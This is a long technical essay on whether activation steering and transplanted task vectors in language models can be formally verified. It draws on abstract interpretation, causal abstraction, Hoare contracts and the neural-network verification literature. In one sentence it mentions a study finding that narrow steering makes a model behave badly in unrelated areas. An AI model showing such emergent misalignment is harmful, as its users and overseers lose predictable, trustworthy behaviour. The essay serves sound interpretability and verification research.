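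The method also tests only 16 operations for finding the code and four for checking it in each family of puzzles. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a new operation could separate activations that appear equivalent under the existing ones. Their finding is therefore closer to one of Daikon's likely invariants, which hold in every run observed so far, than to a proof.

### Activations that no prompt produces

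A proof about the later layers has to state which activations it covers. One natural choice, the set of activations that prompts can produce, almost surely excludes steered activations, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. "Non-surjective" here means that prompts can't produce every point in the activation space.

Mishra and colleagues' proof extends a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the weights start from random values, and the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a real-analytic function of the weights. This is a kind of smooth function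 that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any prompt's steered activation equals another's natural activation is also zero.

A toy model with a single weight w shows the idea. Let prompts A, B and C produce the activations w, w² and w³, and let the steering vector be the difference between B and A, which is w² − w. Steering C gives

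w³ + w² − w.

This equals one of the three natural activations only if w is −2, −1, 0 or 1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of these values. But steering A gives w + w² − w = w², which is always the activation of B. The theorem excludes this exception by requiring the steering vector to average over at least two prompts on each side. Mishra and colleagues also show that if someone designs a vector to match a natural activation at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

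The result was checked on three models with up to about a billion parameters. A search program tries every token in the first position until one reproduces the given activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it found no match for even the first token, for any prompt in any model. The nearest natural activations usually belonged to the original prompt, so steering had generally not moved the activations closer to those of another prompt.

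The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors and random vectors added at every token. Function vectors would need a separate, similar argument. A task vector of the kind Hendel and colleagues use is a natural activation, but it is placed among activations from a different prompt. Since an activation almost surely identifies its prompt, no single prompt produces that combination either. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, so it does not cover the rounding in actual computers, though the experiments gave similar results in a model with heavily rounded weights.

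A guarantee that covers only natural activations therefore covers almost no steered runs. But verifiers usually work with larger sets, such as boxes, which also cover points between the natural activations. It is not yet known whether a realistic box around the natural activations would contain the steered ones, because Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close the two are for future work. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives some reason to doubt that it would, because the vectors in that paper were much longer than the natural changes.

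Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network that shows what can go wrong outside the natural set. It has a four-number activation h and three ReLUs:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and B if it is zero. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first activation for B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The steering therefore changes the network's answer to A, but only through u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations.

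Suppose an analyser proved that u₃ is always 0 on natural activations and deleted it to simplify the network. The simplified network would match the original exactly on all four natural activations. On the steered activation, it would give a score of 0 and answer B, while the original gives 0.5 and answers A.

Grant and colleagues also extended the network so that an edit looks harmless in one context but produces an unintended third class in another. They found shifts away from the natural activations in three popular kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of averages. These shifts do not harm the output if they lie in directions that have no effect on the later layers. Researchers can also make the shifts smaller. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curved surface where natural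 activations lie gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Even when a vector reliably produces the right behaviour, it may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot identify the direction that represents a concept. Their proof uses a linear approximation. If o(h) is the vector of logits that follows from activation h, then for a small steering strength λ,

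o(h + λv) ≈ o(h) + λJv,

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of h. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect in this approximation. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

For example, if the output is h₁ + h₂, adding any of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to (h₁, h₂) raises it by 1. An experiment that measures only the output therefore couldn't show which of these vectors the network "really" uses.

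The argument is weaker for real language models. J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the logits for one prompt may have an effect for another. A model also has far more logits than activation dimensions, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on directions with very little effect. They estimate that these make up 86 to 94 percent of the space, based on how activations vary across 200 prompts. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions found this way match those with little effect on the logits. With one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 independent directions, out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

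The experiments compare the strength of five traits, such as formality and politeness, in text from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random vectors at right angles to v made little difference. The average effect size was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. In one case, two methods of extracting a sentiment vector gave directions about 123 degrees apart, yet the resulting texts had similar sentiment scores.

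Two steering vectors can get similar trait scores and still produce different outputs. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The second change barely affected the classifier's formality score, but a guarantee that steering changes nothing else that matters would have to account for it. A proof about one vector therefore does not carry over to another just because the two score the same in tests.

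Two vectors that have the same effect near natural activations can have different effects at full steering strength. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ + ReLU(h₂ − 5), and all natural activations have entries between 0 and 1. Near these activations, adding a small multiple of (1, 0) changes the output exactly as much as adding the same multiple of (0, 1). But starting from (0, 0), adding ten times the first vector gives 10, while adding ten times the second gives 15. A proof that covered only natural activations and small changes to them would not rule out this difference.

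### Proofs about unnatural activations

These results don't show that a transplanted vector is useless or that proofs about it are impossible. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". The claim that Mᵥ(x) = f(x) for every x in D concerns one specified vector, and it can be true even if no prompt produces the resulting activation and many other vectors would work as well.

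Different internal states can also produce the same result at a later stage. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved this for a single attention head, comparing a prompt that has an added token with a steered prompt that doesn't. A head's output is a weighted average of the values it reads from the tokens. Suppose that, before the head scales its weights to add up to 1, the last token has weight 1 and value 4, and the added token would have weight 3 and value 8. Steering can match this by giving the last token weight 4 and value 7, because

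1 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 4 × 7,

and the total weight is 4 in both cases. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a steering vector exists whenever some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. The match is exact for certain states of the token that is reading the information, and the error for other states is at most proportional to their distance from these. The result covers one head in one layer with everything else held fixed, so it does not make steering equivalent to prompting for a whole model.

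Program analysis has the same distinction between what a program does by itself and what can be proved about it. In Monniaux's loop, the variable i starts at 0 and never exceeds 42. If someone pauses the program and sets i to 500, the proof that i stays in [0, 42] no longer applies. But the analyser can start again from a set that includes 500, and the interval [0, 500] is then an invariant that still proves the assertion that i is below 1,000.

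A verifier can likewise start from the activations produced by inserting the vector, even if no prompt could produce them. Shih and colleagues' findings do not prevent this, but they make the two-part proof harder to justify for function vectors. Without evidence that the vector sets a variable, the verifier has to trace its numerical effects through all the later layers. It also cannot use simplifications that hold only for natural activations. In Grant and colleagues' network, an analyser that starts from the steered activation has to keep u₃, and it then computes the correct score of 0.5.

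## Can an explanation of a network be checked as an abstract interpretation is?

A verifier that has to follow a transplanted vector through all the later layers of a language model would have much less work if a short program could replace those layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned, already write such programs for small networks. A proof about the program applies to the network only if someone has shown that the two agree. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this agreement modelled on abstract interpretation, including its maps α and γ.

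### Four conditions on an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues treat the network as a chain of components t₁, …, tₙ, such as its layers. The explanation is a chain of steps e₁, …, eₙ that work on symbols instead of activations. A symbol might be a word, a clause of a formula or the value "true". The map αᵢ converts the activation after component i into symbols, and γᵢ converts symbols back into an activation.

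Write Tᵢ(x) for the network's activation after i components, Eᵢ(x) for the explanation's symbols after i steps, and Rᵢ for the rest of the network, so that the output is t(x) = Rᵢ(Tᵢ(x)). The four axioms are then:

- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Eᵢ(x). Both chains run from the start, and their symbols agree after step i.
- Component equivalence: αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = eᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))). Step i gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own previous activation.
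- Prefix replaceability: t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Eᵢ(x))). The output stays the same if the explanation replaces the first i components.
- Component replaceability: t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(eᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))). The output stays the same if the explanation replaces component i alone.

Each equation must hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε, where x comes from a chosen distribution of inputs.

### Two small transformers

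The researchers' main example is a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. A formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76 percent of the test formulas correctly.

The explanation has three steps. The first layer parses the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test assignments, each activating when particular assignments satisfy the formula. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so even a small network can test them all.

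α₁ reads clauses off the first layer by comparing the layer's activations with a standard activation for each possible clause and picking the closest. γ₁ writes these standard activations back and fills the other positions with averages. α₂ counts a neuron's activation above 0.5 as "true", and γ₂ writes 2 for "true" and 0 for "false". The table gives the measured ε for each step, in percent.

| Condition | Parsing | Trying assignments | Final answer |
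| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

These figures are upper confidence limits, so the 0.004 percent for parsing corresponds to no observed mismatches. That result depends on counting "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause. If order matters, ε rises to 84.9 percent.

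In the middle step, the explanation is wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons for nearly one formula in five. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler explanation, in which a neuron is active whenever the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. It was wrong about the neurons more often (for 30.9 percent of formulas), but disagreed with the model's final answer on only 0.3 percent of formulas, compared with 1.3 percent for the more detailed explanation. So an explanation can predict a network's outputs better than another does and still describe its internals less accurately.

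The second example is an existing explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to this explanation, the model represents the numbers as angles, adds the angles with trigonometric identities, and chooses the answer c that maximises the sum of the cosines of multiples of the angle for a + b − c. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches in their test set, which gave an ε of about 0.03 percent.

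Here, too, the result depends on what counts as equal. The middle step outputs real numbers, which almost never match exactly, so the researchers treated two outputs as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the outputs to one decimal place instead, ε for the two equivalence conditions was 1, the worst possible value.

### Where the analogy with program analysis stops

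Component equivalence looks like the completeness condition from program analysis, α(f(X)) = f♯(α(X)), but that condition must hold for every set of values X. Palumbo and colleagues apply α to one activation at a time and allow the equation to fail on a share ε of inputs. There are up to 10²⁰ formulas with ten clauses and five variables, and they tested 80,000. Only the addition model has few enough inputs (113² = 12,769) to check them all easily.

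In abstract interpretation, γ also returns a set of values, whereas in the work of Palumbo and colleagues it returns a single representative activation. Suppose that an activation is one number, that α maps any number above 0.5 to the symbol "translate", and that the later layers translate only if the number is above 0.9. If γ("translate") is 1, the network passes the test whenever the sampled inputs produce numbers above 0.9. An abstract interpreter would use all the numbers above 0.5, so it would detect that the network can fail to translate when the number is between 0.5 and 0.9.

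Something similar happened in the 2-SAT model. Although α₂ maps any activation above 0.5 to "true", γ₂ has to write 2 to get reliable results. Without this amplification, replacing the first two components changed the model's answer for 24.9 percent of formulas instead of 1.3 percent. So activations with the same symbol did not all affect the rest of the network the same way.

An abstract interpreter can also use a looser description when it cannot compute a precise one, but the explanations that Palumbo and colleagues test must give a single symbol, which is either right or wrong.

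### How errors compound

Soundness carries over from single instructions to whole programs at no cost, but error rates add up. The explanation's symbols can be wrong after step i + 1 only if they were already wrong after step i or if step i + 1 introduces an error of its own. If every step satisfies component equivalence with the same ε, then

P(wrong after step i + 1) ≤ P(wrong after step i) + ε,

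and therefore P(wrong after step i) ≤ iε. With an ε of 2 percent, the bound is 20 percent after ten components. After fifty it is 100 percent, which says nothing.

This worst case is possible. If each of fifty components fails on a different fiftieth of the inputs and no later step corrects the errors, the explanation is wrong on every input, although each step is right 98 percent of the time. Independent errors would do less harm, but by Dijkstra's formula they would still make 18 percent of the results wrong after ten components and 64 percent after fifty. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues can derive such a bound only by also assuming that γ exactly undoes α and that no component turns two different activations into the same one.

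Errors can also disappear in later steps. To test this, the researchers replaced 1 percent of the clauses from the parsing step with random ones. With ten clauses per formula, this should spoil 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, of the parsed formulas, and they measured the same rate. After the middle step, 21.2 percent of the results were wrong, but only 3.2 percent of the final answers were. The last step hides many mistakes because several neurons can respond to the same satisfiable formula, and one active neuron is enough for the right answer. Component equivalence for the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own activations, which the random clauses do not affect.

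Even without the added errors, the three component errors sum to a total that would allow 18.6 percent wrong answers, but the measured rate is 1.3 percent. Measuring the whole chain therefore gives a much better estimate than adding up the errors of its parts, but that estimate applies only to formulas sampled in the same way as those tested.

### Causal abstraction

A more common way to test an explanation is to transplant activations and see whether the network responds as the explanation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory that covers these tests and activation steering. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if corresponding changes to the internal variables of each have corresponding effects.

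*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a task with two pairs of objects, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), where the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm uses a variable B₁ to record whether x₁ equals x₂ and a variable B₂ to record whether x₃ equals x₄, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

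A simplified version of their network for this task, with inputs of 0 or 1, computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), r = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), s = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

y = ReLU(p + q − r − s) + ReLU(r + s − p − q),

and answers "yes" if y is 0. The neurons p and q together represent B₁, since both are 0 exactly when x₁ equals x₂.

An interchange intervention can check this. For example, suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0), for which all four neurons are 0 and the answer is "yes", and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), for which p is 1 and q is 0. Copying the source's values of p and q into the base run makes y equal to 1, so the answer changes to "no". The algorithm also answers "no" if B₁ changes from "same" to "different" while B₂ stays "same". The network and the algorithm agree for all 256 combinations of base and source, because y depends only on whether p + q equals r + s.

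Large networks have too many combinations to test every one, and agreement is rarely perfect. Researchers therefore sample pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe this as measuring an approximate causal abstraction.

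Causal abstraction and abstract interpretation both relate detailed states to simpler ones. Causal abstraction compares individual runs and requires equal results, while abstract interpretation follows whole sets of states and requires only that the description cover every result. Causal abstraction has a map like α but usually no γ, because the activations to insert come from real runs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the inverse of α could be used as γ, but if several activations share a symbol, the network would then have to run on sets of activations.

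Causal abstraction has one advantage for questions about transplants, because it covers the effects of changing a run partway through. The replacement experiment of Hendel and colleagues is an interchange intervention, since the inserted activation comes from another run. Adding a function vector does not qualify, because the resulting activation need not occur in any run.

### Any network can match any algorithm

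In the small network above, two particular neurons represent B₁. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also help represent other things. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, one or more of which represent the variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. Most researchers restrict φ to rotations of the activation space.

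Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, when φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. A match is then no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

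The map φ can do this because an activation that identifies its input contains enough information to compute any variable of any algorithm. Since every output is reachable, φ⁻¹ can convert the swapped coordinates into an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. In effect, φ carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting activation into the predicted output.

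The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a task in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With a sufficiently complex φ, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even in models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Palumbo and colleagues' axioms have the same weakness. Suppose a network stores 1/x but is explained as storing x. With unrestricted α and γ, the axioms cannot distinguish the two, because α can convert 1/x into x and γ can convert it back. If both maps must be linear, the false explanation fails once x takes enough different values.

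Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained φ on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. They also found that rotations matched the algorithm well only once the 410-million-parameter model had learned the task, whereas the most complex maps worked from the start. This makes rotations look more informative, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring them.

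Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must do more, because people want to know how a system will behave on inputs they have not tried. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that encodes the right answers for known inputs does not support such predictions. They expect maps that fit how the network works to generalise better, and suggest this as one reason to prefer linear maps.

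A verifier's claim has to hold for all inputs, so good predictions for new inputs are not enough. Knowing only that the network and the algorithm match is not enough either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires a separate correspondence between them and parts of the network.

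### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear maps does not completely remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in activation space into what looks like one variable. One direction only separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, g and n. The number g is −1 if a sentence's subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, but the rest of the network ignores it. The network writes a plural verb if n is positive and a singular verb otherwise, and n is −1 for all the test sentences because their subjects are singular. Now consider the false explanation that feminine subjects cause plural verbs. The linear map

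φ(g, n) = (g, n − g), with φ⁻¹(u, w) = (u, w + u),

turns a masculine base (−1, −1) into (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with 1, from a feminine source, gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ turns into the activation (1, 1). The verb becomes plural, as the false explanation predicts. With a feminine base and a masculine source, the activation becomes (−1, −3) and the verb stays singular, again as predicted. Yet the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

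The researchers found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B. They also studied a more plausible explanation, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Setting this variable to "no carry" in 27 + 64 = 91, for instance, should change the answer to 81. They could not find the variable using rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found two directions that controlled the answer as expected. When they removed both directions from the activations, the model still added correctly 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.1 percent before. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result suggests that the model does not normally rely on these directions to carry.

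A task vector that makes the model translate could mislead researchers in the same way.

### A stand-in that is sound by construction

The methods above begin with a simple explanation and then measure how often it is right. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, build a simpler network that is guaranteed to cover the original. They merge groups of neurons and replace the exact weights with sets of possible weights, such as intervals. The output T(x) of the abstract network is the set of all outputs that some choice of these weights can produce. It over-approximates the original network N if

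N(x) ∈ T(x) for every input x.

Any property that holds for everything in T(x) then holds for N(x) as well.

One of their examples has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its three outputs are the sum of the two neurons, the first neuron alone and the second alone. For x = 1, the outputs are (1, 1, 0). We can merge the two neurons into one neuron, m, whose input weight can be anything from −1 to 1. The weight from m to the first output is 2, and the weights to the other two outputs can each be anything from 0 to 2.

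For a positive x, choosing the input weight ½ gives m = x/2. With output weights 2, 2 and 0, the outputs are (x, x, 0), as in the original network. For a negative x, the weights −½, 2, 0 and 2 reproduce the original outputs. The abstract network therefore always covers the right answer, but it also covers wrong ones, such as (2, 2, 2) for x = 1, so an analyser that uses it may raise false alarms.

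The guarantee depends on the activation function. With a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs, the two original neurons are 1 and −½ when x = 1, and the outputs are (½, 1, −½). The merged network computes each output by multiplying m by a nonnegative weight, so one output cannot be positive while another is negative. The original output is therefore outside T(1), and the merged network is unsound. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove which activation functions make this merging sound, and describe how to adapt the method for common networks that do not meet the conditions.

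An abstract network is a smaller network with looser weights, so it may not help anyone understand what the original does. The method also covers only layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights and then apply a function to each result separately, so it would need to handle attention heads before an abstract network could replace the later layers of a language model.

### A task vector in the role of γ

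A task vector fits Palumbo and colleagues' γ fairly well. The symbol would be "translate into Spanish", α would be a classifier that reads the task from an activation, and γ would return the task vector. Prefix or component replaceability would then require that swapping the original activation for this vector changes the model's output on at most a share ε of prompts. Hendel and colleagues came close to testing this, but they inserted the vector into prompts without examples and scored the model against the correct answer rather than its own original output.

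Defining α does not guarantee a working γ. In the Gemma 3 experiments, many of the activations from which the task could be identified did not trigger it.

Abstract interpretation would require γ("translate into Spanish") to be a region rather than a single vector. The region would have to contain every activation that α maps to that symbol, including those from prompts nobody has tried. The proof would then have to show that the later layers translate correctly from every point in the region, for every query in the input domain.

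The smallest box around the 50 vectors that Hendel and colleagues extracted for each task would not be enough, because it could easily leave out the vector from the next prompt. Daikon's likely invariants have the same limitation.

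## What would a guarantee about a transplanted task vector have to state?

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims about every run that starts in a given set of states. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q},

which means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. An example from *FM-Agent* (2026) is {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. For a whole function, the triple works as a contract with the code that calls it. The caller has to make sure that P holds, and can then rely on Q.

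### A contract for a transplant

For a vector v added to the activation h at one layer and token position, the contract has four parts:

- Precondition: the activations that the prompt x has produced so far lie in a set P.
- Transplant: h becomes h + v, and the later layers run.
- Postcondition: the output is the right answer, so Mᵥ(x) = f(x).
- Frame condition: the features on a stated list are the same in Mᵥ(x) as in M(x).

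The frame condition is necessary because a postcondition does not limit side effects. The triple for y := x + 1 would also hold for a command that set y to 2 and erased x. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns one such side effect, in which a narrow steering intervention makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

Hoare's rules allow a proof in two steps. If {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q} hold, so does {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}. Here F₁ inserts v, and F₂ is the later layers. R is then the set P with the activation h shifted by v, which makes the first triple true by definition, so only the second has to be proved.

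Facts about natural activations cannot establish the second triple, because R almost surely contains no natural activations, at least for the steering vectors covered by Mishra and colleagues' theorem. Using the nearest natural activation would not help. When Mishra and colleagues reconstructed prompts from the natural activations closest to the steered ones, the model always responded to these prompts as if it were unsteered.

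### Which prompts the contract covers

Let W be the set of prompts in D on which the transplant satisfies both the postcondition and the frame condition. A verifier that certifies a set C of prompts is sound if every prompt in C is in W, and complete if C also contains all of W. W corresponds to the weakest precondition, which *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines as the most general condition that guarantees the postcondition.

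Even a complete verifier could not certify prompts outside W, and there may be many such prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the worst effects of steering to a few directions in activation space whose influence on the logits varies erratically from one input to the next.

A useful P has to be something one can check before the transplant without knowing the right answer, f(x). "The transplant works on x" is a correct precondition, but checking it requires f(x). In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) searched for checkable preconditions in unsteered ReLU networks. Their preconditions specify which neurons in a hidden layer are on (positive) and which are off (zero), and a verifier tries to prove that every input with this pattern gets a certain output.

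It is easy to prove properties of a pattern that fixes every neuron, but such a pattern may fit only one input and a few close neighbours. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for patterns in which every neuron is needed for the contract to hold. They also measure each pattern's support, the probability that it fits an input.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, extracted patterns of this kind from networks that recognise handwritten digits. They included a neuron in a digit's pattern if it was in the same state for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images. The table shows how many test images followed the pattern for zero.

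| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern (of 980) | Other digits that follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

A lower δ brings more neurons into the pattern, which excludes images of other digits but also most images of zeros. With a suitable δ, Geng and colleagues proved that no input following a pattern is misclassified, and the proved patterns covered up to 84 percent of the test images. Robustness proofs for small neighbourhoods of the training images would have covered none of the test images. For a transplant, P could be a similar pattern in the layers below the insertion point, although most language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU.

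### A proof about a vector that performs no operation

The small ReLU network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂ can serve as a test case. Its hidden values h = (p, q) are the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The margin is defined as −(p + q), and the network outputs "match" if the margin is zero or more. Without steering, the margin is −|x₁ − x₂|, so the network outputs "match" only when the inputs are equal.

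Now add a times the vector (−1, −1) to h. The margin becomes

−(p − a) − (q − a) = 2a − |x₁ − x₂|.

At a = 0.75, the margin is at least 0.5 on every input, because the distance is never more than 1. Intervals cannot prove this because they only place each steered hidden value in [−0.75, 0.25]. The sum could then be as high as 0.5 and the margin as low as −0.5, so the analysis would raise a false alarm. The linear bounds for the unsteered network still give p + q ≤ 1, which proves that the margin is at least 0.5.

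The proof is correct, but the steered network no longer compares anything. It answers "match" for both (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A larger vector makes the proof even easier. Interval analysis gives a lower bound of 2a − 2, so from a = 1 onwards even this crude method is enough to prove that the answer is always "match".

The same can happen in a transformer that normalises the input to each layer. As the strength λ grows, the normalised h + λv approaches a vector that depends only on v (unless all entries of v are equal). Later layers also have normalised inputs, so they can add only a limited amount to the residual stream. In the limit, the model predicts the same next token for every prompt. A proof that "casa" has the highest logit might be easy to find at that strength, but the model would answer "casa" for every English word. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were far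 longer than natural changes in the activations, so this risk is worth checking for.

A smaller dose of the same vector does perform an operation. At a = 0.25, the margin is 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|, and the network answers "match" exactly when the inputs are at most 0.5 apart. The vector has turned a test for equality into a test for approximate equality. The right postcondition is therefore

margin ≥ 0 exactly when |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.5.

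This holds at a = 0.25 and fails at a = 0.75. A verifier can prove it by splitting the inputs into three regions according to z = x₁ − x₂. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, the linear bounds give p + q ≤ 0.5, so the margin is at least 0. For z above 0.5, p is z and q is 0, so the margin is 0.5 − z, which is negative. For z below −0.5, the same argument applies with p and q swapped.

A postcondition in ordinary programming also has to relate the output to the input. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), the contract for a function that finds the largest number in a list requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be in the list itself. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would satisfy the contract.

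### Vacuous guarantees

A hardware specification can pass verification for the wrong reason. For example, a system that never makes a request satisfies the requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes industrial experience that about 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Beer and others, and reports that commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity.

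A property is vacuous if some part of it makes no difference to whether it holds. One can check a task vector's contract for vacuity by changing each part in turn. If no prompt satisfies P, the contract is true but never applies. If every prompt in D has the same correct answer, a vector that forces this answer will pass, so D must include queries with different answers. If the model already answers correctly without v, a vector of zeros would also pass, so an informative contract needs prompts on which M(x) differs from f(x).

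### Writing down the operation

All of this assumes a formal definition of f, which can be difficult to give. Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that to prove an image classifier recognises dogs, one would have to define mathematically which images show a dog, and with such a definition "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

Task vectors face the same dilemma. Capitalising a word or copying the first item of a list is easy to define, but a few lines of ordinary code can do it. Language models are more useful for translation, but nobody has a formal definition of a correct translation. A dictionary of accepted answers formally defines correctness only for the words it contains, and if it is short, every word can be tested without a verifier.

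One way round this is to define f by the model's own behaviour. If S is a fixed set of examples, the postcondition could be Mᵥ(x) = M(S, x), which requires the vector to have the same effect as the examples. This is precise even for tasks that nobody can define. But the model may make errors even with the examples, and a vector that met this postcondition would reproduce all of them.

Honesty is harder to define than translation. An honest speaker asserts only what they believe, so the postcondition would have to refer to what the model takes to be true. That would require a second internal representation, which someone would also have to verify. A list of factual questions with known answers avoids this problem, but it tests accuracy, and an honest model can be mistaken.

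Bollig points out that some useful properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input, do not require a definition of correctness. A guarantee for a translation vector could require that the answer stay the same when the prompt's layout changes. But a vector that makes the model give every query the same answer would also pass this test, so robustness can only supplement a postcondition that ties the answer to the query.

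### From sets of vectors to sentences

Even with a good definition of f, a verifier works with sets of vectors, while users care about sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this mismatch, which they call the embedding gap. They trained two small sentence classifiers, one for the robot question that also appears in the verification competition and one for medical questions. They tried to prove that each classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside boxes around the vectors of its training sentences. To see how much language the boxes covered, they generated variations of the sentences, for example by changing letters or the order of words, and counted how many fell inside a box.

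| Classifier | Type of box | Boxes proved | Variations inside a box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot questions | Cube, ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level variations | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ±0.005 around each sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ±0.05 around each sentence | 5.00% | 28.49% |
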